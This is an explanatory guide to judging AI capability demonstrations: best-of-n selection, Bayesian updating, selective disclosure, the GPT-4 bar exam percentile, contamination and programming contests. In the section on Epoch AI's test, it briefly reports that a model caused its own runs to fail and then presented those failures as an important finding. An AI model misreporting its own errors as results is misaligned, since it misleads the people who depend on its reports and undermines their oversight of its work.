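Six questions cover most of what a forecaster needs to know about a demonstration. The answers may be in a footnote, a video description or a technical report that few people read, as they were for GPT-2 and Gemini. If an answer is missing, the forecaster should make a cautious assumption without treating the success as fake. A missing answer is also weak evidence that there was more than one attempt, since a team that succeeded on its first try has a good reason to mention it.

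Making the forecast twice, once with the cautious assumption and once with a generous one, shows how much the missing answer matters. If the two forecasts are far apart, it is worth looking for the answer or waiting for an independent trial. The calculation in the next section also uses the assumed number of attempts.

| Question | What to assume if there is no answer |
|---|---|
| **Attempts:** How many tries were there, across all runs and model versions, and did the team stop at the first success? | At least ten if a try costs almost nothing. If each costs hundreds of dollars or more, a few, including dry runs. |
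| **Budget:** What did all the attempts cost together? | The cost of the successful run is a minimum. The total could be tens of times higher, as it was in Epoch AI's test. |
| **Human help:** Who wrote the prompts, gave hints or stepped in? | An expert helped. Count the result as something a person and a model did together. |
| **Choice of task:** Who chose the task, and when? | The developer chose it after seeing the system succeed. Expect a lower success rate on other tasks. |
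| **Judging:** Who decided that it was a success, and what did they check? | The developer did, from the final result. Treat the success as provisional until an outsider has checked it. |
| **Failures:** What else did this team try, and who else tried the same thing? | There were failures that nobody reported. Take the starting success rate from a test that counted them, on tasks as similar as possible. |

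## Calculating how far the success should move a forecast

Suppose a company announces that its new agent has completed a difficult task, and a forecaster wants to know how often the agent would succeed on repeated attempts. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the success rate, p, can only be 1%, 20% or 80%. The forecaster gives these rates starting probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, based on how comparable agents have done. The expected success rate is then 14.6%, the average of the three rates weighted by their probabilities.

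Bayes' rule works for three hypotheses much as it does for two:

1. For each rate, find how probable the announcement would be if that rate were the true one.
2. Multiply the result by the rate's starting probability.
3. Divide each product by the total of all three, so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

The number of attempts enters at the first step.

### One attempt, the best of 100, or either

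If the company promised to make one attempt and report the result, the probability of a success is p. If it made 100 independent attempts and would have announced a success on any of them, the probability of an announced success is 1 − (1 − p)^100, which is the formula for pass@100. An agent with a 1% success rate fails all 100 times with probability 0.99^100, or 0.366, so the company would have a success to announce with probability 0.634. For the two better agents, that probability is practically 1.

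Often the forecaster doesn't know which of these happened. If both seemed equally likely beforehand and companies never announce failures, the probability of an announcement is the average of the two figures. For the 1% agent, that is (0.01 + 0.634) ÷ 2, or 0.322.

| Success rate | Starting probability | One announced attempt | Best of 100 | Either, equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006, so 4% | 0.6 × 0.634 = 0.380, so 49% | 0.6 × 0.322 = 0.193, so 42% |
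| 20% | 30% | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.060, so 41% | 0.3 × 1 = 0.300, so 38% | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.180, so 39% |
| 80% | 10% | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.080, so 55% | 0.1 × 1 = 0.100, so 13% | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090, so 19% |
| Total of the products | | 0.146 | 0.780 | 0.463 |
| Chance that the next attempt succeeds | 15% | 52% | 18% | 24% |

A success in a single announced attempt makes 80% the most likely of the three success rates. A success chosen as the best of 100 attempts raises the probability of the 80% rate by only three percentage points, and the 1% rate remains the most likely.

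When the number of attempts is unknown, the success is also evidence about that number. A single attempt would succeed 14.6% of the time, while 100 attempts would produce at least one success 78% of the time, so seeing a success raises the probability that there were 100 attempts from 50% to 84%. Weighting the answers for one attempt and for 100 by these updated probabilities gives a 19% chance that the success rate is 80%. A simple average of the two answers would wrongly give 34%.

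Extra attempts quickly weaken the evidence. The likelihood ratio between the 80% and 1% rates is 80 for one attempt, about 10 for the best of ten, 1.6 for the best of 100 and almost exactly 1 for the best of 1,000. After a success in 1,000 attempts, the probabilities are back to 60%, 30% and 10%, so the forecaster has learned almost nothing about which rate is right.

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, apply the same formula to scientific results picked from many AI-assisted analyses. In their main example, a genuine effect looks convincing 90% of the time and a false one 2% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 45. If a researcher reports the best of 20 analyses, the ratio falls to about 2.7. They connect this to John Ioannidis's argument that most published research findings are false. If a convincing result would turn up whether or not a hypothesis is true, the share of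 published findings that are true is no higher than the share of hypotheses that were true to begin with.

### Ruling out "cannot"

The best-of-100 success is much stronger evidence about whether the agent can do the task at all than about how often it succeeds. We can add a fourth hypothesis, that p is 0, with a starting probability of 20%, and scale the others down to 48%, 24% and 8%. An agent that can never do the task has no chance of a genuine success in any number of attempts, so the product for this hypothesis is zero. The other three start in the same proportions as before, so they again end up at 49%, 38% and 13%. The probability that the agent cannot do the task has fallen from 20% to zero, while the probability of the 80% rate has risen from 8% to 13%.

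This assumes the success is genuine, and repeated attempts give a faulty grader more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the grader passes one in every 1,000 wrong answers. An agent that can never do the task would then have about a 9.5% chance of seeming to succeed at least once in 100 attempts. After a best-of-100 success, the probability that the agent can never do the task is still about 3%, compared with about 0.2% after a success on one announced attempt.

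Lucky guesses have the same effect. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested a small language model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 tries per problem, the model got every problem right at least once, which they argue reflects chance more than reasoning. Picking at random among 30 answers gives a 97% chance of being right at least once in 100 tries, so a best-of-100 success on such a problem is hardly evidence of ability. A long computer-checked proof is better evidence, because nobody could find one by guessing at random.

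Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend measuring how often a convincing result appears when the claimed effect is absent. For an AI demonstration, testers could give the task to a system they know cannot do it, allow the same number of attempts, and pick the best result in the same way. If that result also looks like a success, the original demonstration is weak evidence.

### The general result

Three possible rates are convenient, but p could be anything from 0 to 1. The simplest starting point is a uniform prior, which treats every value as equally likely and so has a mean of 1/2. After the news that at least one of n independent attempts succeeded, the mean becomes:

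mean of p = [1/2 − 1/((n + 1)(n + 2))] ÷ [1 − 1/(n + 1)]

The second bracket is the chance of at least one success, averaged over all values of p. It equals 1 minus 1/(n + 1), because the chance that every attempt fails, (1 − p)^n, averages 1/(n + 1). The first bracket is the average of p multiplied by the chance of at least one success. Dividing the first bracket by the second gives the new mean, just as dividing by the total did in the table.

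The formula simplifies to 1/2 + 1/(2(n + 2)). The mean is about 67% when n = 1, 54% when n = 10, and 50.5% when n = 100, barely above the 50% where it started.

"The first success came on attempt n" differs from "at least one success in n" because it means that the first n − 1 attempts failed. With a uniform prior, the mean success rate after a first success on attempt n is 2/(n + 2), which is 17% for n = 10 and 2% for n = 100. A label such as "ten tries", which OpenAI put on GPT-2's unicorn story, could mean either. In the three-rate example, at least one success in ten leaves a 24% probability that the success rate is 80%. If the first success came on the tenth attempt, the 80% rate is practically ruled out, and the 1% and 20% rates have probabilities of about 40% and 60%.

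A uniform prior is too optimistic for most hard tasks, since it makes a success rate above 80% as likely as one below 20%. Forecasters can choose more realistic starting probabilities using data like that of Dragoi and colleagues, who report how many problems a model solves at a given rate or better. Across five kinds of mathematics problem, their small model solved about 15% of problems at least one time in five, but only about 1% at least four times in five. Versions trained further on related problems solved 20–34% at least one time in five and 12–23% at least four times in five, so even for them, success rates below 20% were far more common than rates above 80%. Current models would do far better on those problems, but on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, high rates are probably still much rarer than low ones.

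### Related attempts, different tasks and several teams

The best-of-n formula assumes that attempts are independent. If all 100 attempts used the same badly worded prompt, many would fail for the same reason, and the agent would have had fewer real chances to get lucky. Kamitani and Shirakawa therefore replace n with an effective number of independent tries. If the 100 attempts were equivalent to only 20 independent ones, the 80% rate would fall to 20% instead of 13%. A forecaster who ignores the connection between attempts therefore discounts the success too heavily.

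The same connection has the opposite effect when a company shows several successes. Ten videos of one model exploiting the same shortcut each time are worth much less than ten independent successes, so multiplying ten likelihood ratios would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

A forecaster also has to decide whether p refers to this task or to tasks like it. In an example by Milletarì and Kundu, an agent succeeds on 20% of attempts at one task and 80% at another. It receives the harder task three-quarters of the time, so its overall success rate is 35%. If it succeeds once, the chance that it received the easier task rises from 25% to 57%, and a second attempt at the same task has a 54% chance of success. But if it receives a new task at random, with the same odds as before, its chance of success is still 35%. The forecaster already knew the agent's success rate on each task, so the success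 was evidence only about which task it had received.

When several teams try, how far one success should move a forecast depends on how much their systems have in common. Suppose 100 teams each make one attempt and only those that succeed announce it. If they all use the same model in the same way, an announcement is a best-of-100 result for that model, even though the successful team tried only once. If each team has built its own agent, and one agent's success rate doesn't help predict another's, the successful agent has passed a one-attempt test and the 55% figure applies. Most real cases fall in between, since many teams build their agents on the same few models.

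### What silence about attempts reveals

In the running example, a company that succeeded on its only attempt could, by saying so, raise the forecaster's probability of an 80% success rate from 19% to 55%. If the company doesn't say so, that suggests it made more than one attempt.

In economics, Grossman (1981) takes this argument much further in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. He imagines a seller with a box that can hold 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are inside and cannot lie about it, but may be vague or say nothing. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume that the box is empty. A seller who expects this reasoning does best by stating the true number.

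The same reasoning applies to attempts. Companies that needed one attempt say so, which means that the silent ones needed at least two. Companies that needed two then have a reason to say so, to avoid being taken for worse. This repeats until silence implies the largest number of attempts that anyone thought possible. Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who can hide information about a product but cannot falsify it. Buyers assume that anything hidden is unfavorable, so the salesman does best to reveal everything.

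Milgrom also noted that this result rests on a strong assumption, that buyers can check a statement like "I have reported everything I know". A video can prove that an agent succeeded, but not that there were no other attempts. Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, studied what happens when the audience doesn't know how much data the sender has. Senders with a lot of data drop the unfavorable part and imitate those who have less data but better results. The audience responds with partial skepticism, which hurts honest senders who have shown everything. Similarly, an AI company that succeeded on its only attempt gets less credit because others might have hidden their failures. It can avoid this by announcing the test in advance or letting an outsider run it.

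The argument can also fail when the sender may have no evidence to disclose. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* and *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) both describe a 1985 model by the economist Ronald Dye in which some senders have no evidence. Senders with poor evidence then stay silent, and receivers can't distinguish them from senders with none. Similarly, if a company doesn't report how many attempts it made, outsiders can't tell whether it never counted them or counted them and disliked the result.

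Another exception arises when the audience has only a few possible responses, the case studied in *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022). For example, a customer deciding only whether to ask for a trial might ask for one even if the success took five attempts rather than two. A company that needed two would then gain nothing by disclosing it, so its silence wouldn't suggest that it needed more.

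Real audiences may also be too trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which senders chose whether to reveal what they knew. They revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, and many receivers weren't skeptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, the senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate, so the senders had a reason to stay quiet.

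A forecaster can account for a company's silence about its number of attempts by estimating how often a company that succeeded on its only attempt would say so. Suppose that 70% would, and that no company lies. If a company is silent, the 80% rate then has a probability of 15%. That probability would be 19% if silence were uninformative, and 13% if every company that made only one attempt said so. The adjustment is small because the success had already made many attempts much more likely than one.

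### When the best result is more informative

Selection can help the audience. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer has time for only a few of the salesman's observations, and the salesman shows the most favorable ones. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, asked whether the best results from a larger batch are more or less informative than the same number of random results. The University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker* gives the example of an exam candidate who picks favorite questions from a longer list. An examiner who knows how long the list was may learn either more or less from those answers than from answers to random questions.

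Whether selection helps or harms the decision maker depends on how results vary around the true ability. The reverse hazard rate is the probability density at a given result divided by the probability of getting that result or a lower one. For any two levels of ability, the relevant ratio is the higher level's reverse hazard rate divided by the lower level's. Selection always helps if this ratio always grows as the result gets better (log-supermodularity), and always harms if it always shrinks (log-submodularity).

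Some common kinds of random variation show why. Suppose each score is the true ability plus noise.

- With normal noise, the familiar bell curve, the best of several scores is more informative than a single score. Very high scores are so rare that the best of ten lands in a fairly narrow range, with a spread (standard deviation) only 0.59 times that of a single score.
- With exponential noise, a score never falls below the true ability but can rise far above it. The best of ten then has a spread 1.24 times that of a single score, so it is less informative.
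- Gumbel noise, a lopsided bell curve, lies exactly on the boundary. Taking the best of ten raises the score by a predictable amount and leaves the spread unchanged.

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2026), in *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting*, extended the analysis to the second-best result, the third-best and so on. They also asked when the best of a very large number of draws would reveal the truth completely, which requires the likelihood ratio favoring a stronger system over a weaker one to grow without limit as results improve.

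The best score from several runs can tell the audience more than the score from one random run, but only if they know how many runs there were. Suppose a model scores 70 on a test where its scores are normally distributed from run to run, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If 70 was the best of ten runs, luck added 7.7 points on average, so a good estimate of the model's usual score is about 62. That estimate has a standard deviation of 2.9 points, compared with 5 points for an estimate from one random run. But if the number of runs could be anything from one to 100, the right correction could be anything from zero to 12.5 points, and the estimate is no longer more precise than one from a single random run.

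These results apply to scores that vary continuously, but many demonstrations only succeed or fail. For those demonstrations, failures provide most of the information, and companies don't announce them. If the company in the running example had promised to report the outcome of 100 attempts whatever happened, 100 failures would have practically ruled out both the 20% and 80% success rates. A single announced failure would have left those rates with probabilities of 28% and 2%, respectively.

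### Estimating pass@k from repeated runs

If someone has run the agent several times, the forecaster can estimate pass@k from the results. For a task with c successes in n runs, Chen and colleagues use:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only failures. If three of ten runs succeed, for example, 21 of the 252 possible groups of five runs contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

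This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions of the test. If the true success rate is 30%, the true pass@5 is 83%, and estimates from many sets of ten runs also average 83%. Putting each set's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^5 would instead give an average of 76%, because sets with unusually few successes lower the result more than sets with unusually many raise it. Chen and colleagues found that some of this gap remains even when n is more than five times k.

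The estimator requires at least k runs and assumes that they are independent attempts at the same task by an unchanged agent. It also assumes that the tester fixed the number of runs in advance and counted them all. A tester who stops at the first success and reports one success in however many runs it took will overstate the success rate on average. For an agent with a true success rate of 20%, such reports would average 40%.

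Each run also has to be a complete attempt. In *Beyond Pass@k* (a different paper from Dragoi and colleagues'), Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn against counting a single program's tests as separate runs. In their example, one program passes four of its ten tests and another passes two of its five. Treating the tests as runs gives pass@5 scores of 98% and 100%, even though both programs failed. Each program should count as one run with no successes.

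For one successful run, the estimator gives a pass@1 of 100%, so a forecaster with only one success needs starting probabilities. These matter much less with more runs. If the agent in the running example made ten new attempts and succeeded three times, the 20% rate would have a probability above 99%, whether the original success was the company's only attempt or the best of 100.

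## Reading exam scores

An exam score has an advantage over most demonstrations because it includes the failures. A score of 76% means the model got 24% of the exam wrong. Four questions help a forecaster interpret a score, and they also apply to the programming contests and time-horizon measurements in the next two sections.

- Who chose the tasks? Exam boards write their questions without any AI company in mind, but a company can choose which exams to report.
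- How many attempts did the model get? Attempts with different prompts count, as well as repeated runs.
- Which humans are the comparison? The same score can look excellent against one group and mediocre against another.
- How far is the test from the work in the forecast? Answering questions about contracts is some distance from negotiating one.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Law graduates in the US usually have to pass a bar exam before they can practice. Many states use the Uniform Bar Exam, which is half multiple choice and half written and has a maximum score of 400. In March 2023, *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* reported that OpenAI's new model had scored 297, above the highest pass mark in the country, which was Arizona's 273. Daniel Martin Katz, a law professor at Illinois Tech, ran the test with another researcher and the legal AI company Casetext.

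The announcement also put GPT-4 in the 90th percentile, meaning it did better than about 90% of the people who take the exam. OpenAI, which gave the score as 298, reported the same percentile, and the claim spread widely. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to trace the percentile's source. OpenAI's technical report cited none, and the organization that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. Katz and colleagues' draft paper mentioned the figure only in a footnote, which referred to a chart from "a recent exam administration". The chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois fits, since it put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

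The same score earns a higher percentile in February than in July, because many of the people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, there were 426 repeat takers and 284 first-timers. In the Illinois charts, the median score was about 264 for February and 282 for July. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with other groups, and its percentile fell each time.

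| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row follows from the one above it. Out of every 100 first-time takers, about 62 score below GPT-4, but 31 of those 62 score below 270, the most common pass mark. That leaves 69 who pass, of whom 31 did worse than GPT-4, or 45%. (The paper's abstract says 48%, which matches a score of 300 in its own conversion table.)

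These figures are estimates. The February and July rows use an Illinois exam that was similar but not identical to the Uniform Bar Exam, and the other two assume that scores follow a bell curve. The 15th percentile is the least reliable figure because Martínez calculated it by removing everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, although some of those people pass by doing well on multiple choice. Including them would raise GPT-4's percentile. The fall from the 90th percentile to about the middle of the group doesn't depend on excluding them.

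Martínez also reran the multiple-choice half of the exam 50 times. GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, almost exactly the 75.7% that Katz and colleagues had found over 18 runs, so the original result wasn't one lucky run. The prompt affected the score more. GPT-4 got 70.9% with a bare instruction to answer the question, which put it at the 64th percentile of first-time takers, and 79.5% with a carefully written prompt that included worked examples, which put it at the 87th.

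The marks for the written half are less certain. Lawyers on Katz's team compared GPT-4's answers with sample good answers from Maryland, but nobody knew what marks those samples had received. The lawyers had no official marking guide and no reported training as bar examiners, and at first they knew they were marking GPT-4's answers. If they were nine points too generous, GPT-4's written score falls from the 42nd percentile of first-time takers to the 24th.

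Katz and colleagues had anticipated some of this criticism in their paper. They accepted that marking essays involves judgment, but argued that the sample answers and multiple reviewers made it unlikely that any error was large enough "to alter the ultimate conclusion of passage". Independent lawyers who marked some answers blind gave scores that matched or exceeded theirs. Martínez agreed that the marks would have to be wildly wrong to change a pass into a fail. GPT-4 had 28 points to spare in most states, so its written score would have to drop from 140 to below 112 for it to fail there.

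That is a good defense of the pass, but it doesn't support the percentile, which is a separate claim. A forecast that an AI would pass the bar exam by the end of 2023 came true, but the same test didn't support a forecast that an AI would write better than most newly qualified lawyers.

The re-analysis still shows a large improvement from GPT-3.5, the previous model, to GPT-4. Martínez put GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd percentile of first-time takers, 60 percentile points below GPT-4. Anyone forecasting the next model needed to take that improvement seriously, whichever comparison group they preferred.

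### Why a model's score can mean less than a person's

A bar exam tests only a small part of what lawyers do. It works reasonably well for people because someone who can pass it has usually spent years studying law and can also do many things the exam leaves out, such as noticing that a document is missing or asking a client the right question. A language model may be able to pass the exam without having these other abilities.

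Suppose that 95% of people who would make competent lawyers pass the bar exam, and so do 30% of those who wouldn't. The likelihood ratio is then about 3, meaning that a competent person is about three times as likely to pass as an incompetent one. Suppose also that 95% of the models that can do a junior lawyer's job pass, and so do 90% of those that can't. The ratio for models is about 1.06, so a pass hardly changes the forecast. These figures are invented, but the ones for models are a reasonable picture of the bar exam today, since even GPT-4 could pass it.

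GPT-4 also had an advantage over human candidates. The exam is closed-book, but Martínez points out that a model trained on a huge amount of text can effectively take it open-book. This helps most with recalling rules, and GPT-4 did far better on multiple choice than on written answers. A person with the same total would probably have had more even marks. Separate marks for each part are therefore more informative than the total. Martínez notes that other researchers found GPT-4 below average on law school exams, which a forecaster would have expected from its written marks but not from its "90th percentile" result.

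Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give three more reasons why benchmark scores can overstate a model's ability to do useful work. Benchmark designers often set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones, without comparing either to people. They also favor tasks that are easy to grade. And developers sometimes train a model for the benchmark, much as a school might teach to the SAT. So even the steep rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam is weak evidence about a job whose tasks look nothing like exam questions.

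### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination means that test questions, or their answers, were in the text used to train the model. The model may then recall an answer that it couldn't have worked out. Contamination can happen without anyone intending it, because developers collect training text from much of the internet.

In March 2023 the engineer Horace He tried GPT-4 on some of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. It solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. Most of GPT-4's training data was from September 2021 or earlier. Twenty problems is a small sample, but if a problem's age made no difference, the chance that the ten solved problems would be exactly the ten old ones would be about 1 in 185,000. Unless the recent problems were much harder, GPT-4 had probably seen the old ones or their solutions.

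The bar exam test used official multiple-choice questions that the exam's publisher had already released, so contamination was possible there too, though this doesn't show that it happened.

The best protection is a fresh exam, with questions written after the model's training ended and kept private until the test. Contests with live human entrants usually provide one automatically. But a fresh exam is a fair comparison only if it is about as hard as the old one, and matching the difficulty isn't easy.

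Epoch AI faced this problem when it tested models on the strategy game Slay the Spire. The game is almost ten years old, so the models' training data contains a lot about it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that researchers therefore also tested models on the sequel, which came out in 2026. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, though, so the higher win rate may not rule out memorization.

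Human results help correct for this. The best players win an estimated 85% of games at the original's hardest setting and about 95% in the sequel, so their odds of winning are about 3.4 times as high in the sequel. GPT-6 Astra's odds were 2.6 times as high. The model gained a little less than people did, so knowledge of the old game may have helped it somewhat. But it clearly could play a game it knew much less about.

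### Epoch AI's test on its own work

One way to make a test more like a job is to use the job's own tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* recommended choosing tasks that people do regularly and checking repeatedly how well AI does them. In the first trial, researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over some of his own work, and the AI failed every task.

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a larger version, with 11 tasks and six models. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers and the design of research projects. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

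The graders used a rubric, a list of the requirements they would expect a human employee to meet. A score of 100% meant Epoch AI could safely hand the task over. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it.

Some of the mistakes were serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to copy, but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. The models did better on clearly defined work such as programming and data analysis.

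A model that scores 65% on a rubric may fully succeed at far fewer than 65% of tasks. Suppose a task has ten requirements and the model has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently. It would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. If its chance on each were 90%, it would meet all ten 35% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. Real requirements are related, so complete successes are probably more common than this. But a rubric score can still rise for a long time while almost none of the model's work is acceptable, and then a small further rise can make much of it acceptable.

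Epoch AI dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. Dropping the task makes sense for a test of the work that remains to be automated, but a forecaster estimating how much of the organization's work AI can do should include it. The test also has only 11 tasks, so a model that fails all of them could still have a true success rate of up to about 24% on such work.

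The six models Hong tested in November 2026 also fell short, even though two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

A forecaster could have used the benchmark index to pick the strongest models, but not to tell whether even those were good enough. In October, GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index at 169, and Fable 5.1 scored 166. Both led the test on real work, while open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with the clearly defined tasks.

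### Evidence from legal work

Since 2023, tests of AI models' legal skills have become more like real legal work. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, released in 2025, includes writing legal briefs among many other professional tasks. Experts compare a model's work with a person's without knowing which is which, which avoids one of the problems with GPT-4's bar exam essays. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to human performance in nearly all the sectors tested.

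This is some of the better evidence that exams predict performance on real work. Within three years of GPT-4 passing the bar exam, AI was producing professional documents that experts often rated as highly as human work. The win rate of OpenAI's own models had also climbed from roughly 10%, so progress on exams and on these tasks went together. But Claude did particularly well in retail, wholesale and government work, so its overall result is only indirect evidence about law. Judging a finished brief also can't show whether the model would have asked for a fact that the client forgot to mention.

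APEX-Agents, another benchmark, tests an earlier part of the job, finding the right material. Corporate lawyers, investment banking analysts and management consultants created its tasks. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* explains that the model works in a simulated office full of files and applications, many of them irrelevant, and graders mark the result against a rubric. About 90% of the tasks require a written response rather than a finished file, which makes the test less realistic in that respect.

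GDPx, the newest of these tests, comes from the research company SemiAnalysis and has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall in November 2026 but called it bad at software engineering. A law firm should therefore look only at the legal results. If the tasks are spread evenly, only about 19 are legal, and a 50% success rate on 19 tasks has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

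Results also depend heavily on how good the work has to be. Fortune's *MIT finds AI mostly produces minimally sufficient work* (2026) describes a study that tested AI on many kinds of work tasks. By late 2025, models reached a score of 7, good enough to use without edits, in about 65% of tasks. Their chance of reaching 9, or "superior", never exceeded 50%. Plenty of work that needs several steps, creativity or precision only has to be good enough, so Fortune goes too far in concluding that AI is more likely to fail than succeed at it. A 7 may be fine for a first draft that a senior lawyer will revise, whereas a brief in an important case may need a 9.

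A firm that wants to forecast its own use of AI can get better evidence than any of these scores. It could take 20 recent assignments, chosen before anyone sees how the model does on them, and run the model once on each. A partner would then mark the results alongside its junior lawyers' work on the same assignments, without knowing who or what wrote each piece. Twenty assignments would give only a rough success rate, but it would show how the model compares with the firm's junior lawyers on the firm's own work, marked to the standard it needs.

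## Reading competitive programming results

Programming contests avoid two weaknesses of exams. Their problems are new, and human contestants attempt the same ones under the same rules. But the rules limit only how many programs a contestant may submit. An AI system can write thousands more and choose among them, so a forecaster needs to know how many programs the system wrote and how many it submitted.

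### How a contest works

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) describes a typical contest as five to ten problems in about three hours. Each problem comes with a few example tests, which pair an input with the correct output. Contestants send their programs to a server, which runs them on a larger set of hidden tests. A program must give the right answers within time and memory limits. Contestants lose points or places for submitting wrong programs or solving problems slowly.

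The rules of two leading student contests, which Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) summarize in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, differ in how they treat wrong answers:

- At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), individuals tackle six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem has subtasks, such as versions with smaller inputs. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best score on each subtask.
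- At the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three share one computer for five hours. A problem counts only if a program passes every hidden test. Each wrong submission on a problem the team later solves adds 20 minutes to its total time, which breaks ties.

Codeforces, the contest site mentioned earlier, also gives regular contestants a rating based on their results. If contestants A and B have ratings R_A and R_B:

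chance that A finishes ahead of B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 400 points therefore means a 91% chance of finishing ahead.

The example tests make contests well suited to best-of-many methods. A system can write a huge number of programs, run them all on the examples and discard those that fail, without using up any submissions. People can test their programs too, but they have time to write only a few.

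### AlphaCode's ten submissions

DeepMind's AlphaCode, announced in 2022, was the first AI system to compete with typical human contestants. It worked in four steps:

1. Sampling: a language model trained on public code and old contest problems wrote up to a million programs per problem. To make them varied, the researchers requested half in Python and half in C++, and gave the model random topics and difficulty ratings.
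2. Filtering: AlphaCode ran the programs on the example tests, which removed about 99% of them. Tens of thousands could still remain, although on about 10% of problems none did.
3. Clustering: a second model invented new test inputs, and AlphaCode grouped together the programs that gave the same outputs.
4. Submission: AlphaCode submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten. Large groups were the best bet because correct programs agree with each other, while wrong ones can go wrong in many ways.

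Li and colleagues simulated AlphaCode's entry in ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. On average it ranked in the top 54.3%, just below the middle. But its estimated rating of 1238 was higher than that of 72% of people who had entered a contest in the previous six months. This is probably because stronger contestants enter more often, so the field in any one contest is better than recent entrants as a whole. As with GPT-4's bar exam result, the percentile depends on the comparison group.

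AlphaCode needed an average of 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved, which makes it look far more accurate than it was. On a similar set of problems, about 1.5% of the largest model's programs passed even the example tests, counting only the problems it solved.

Generating more programs helped, but with diminishing returns. With ten submissions per problem, AlphaCode's best system solved 21.0% of that set when it chose from 1,000 programs and 34.2% when it chose from a million. Li and colleagues also found that larger models gained more from each increase in the number of programs, so a better model could match a weaker one's score with far fewer.

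### From 10,000 submissions to 50

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an unusually clear comparison of what a system can do with many submissions and with few. In 2024 OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model with extra training on programming, in the IOI. It had ten hours in total and 50 submissions per problem, the same as the human contestants. It wrote 10,000 programs for each problem or each subtask (the paper says both), then grouped and ranked them much as AlphaCode had.

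The system scored 213 out of 600 points, placing it in the 49th percentile. OpenAI also calculated a score of 362.14 with 10,000 submissions per problem, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. OpenAI later gave the same problems to its next model, o3, and returned to the limit of 50 submissions per problem.

| System | Programs submitted per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, choosing at random | 50 | 156 |
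| o1-ioi, live entry | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, higher limit | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3, after the contest | 50, from 1,024 written | 395.64 |

The first three scores come from the same model. It could already write programs good enough for a gold medal, but it couldn't reliably pick them out. Its selection method gained 57 points over choosing at random, out of the 206 that a perfect method could have gained.

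o3 beat the gold threshold within the ordinary limit, and its selection method was much simpler. OpenAI submitted the 50 programs on which the model had used the most computing. o3 had also learned to check its own work during training. For some problems, it wrote a slow but simple program and compared its answers with those of the fast program it meant to submit.

By the time the paper came out in February 2025, the year after the olympiad, a model had beaten the 10,000-submission score with only 50 submissions. Forecasters who had dismissed the earlier score as brute force would have been surprised by how soon this happened. But treating o1-ioi as a gold medallist because of that score would have overrated the system that competed.

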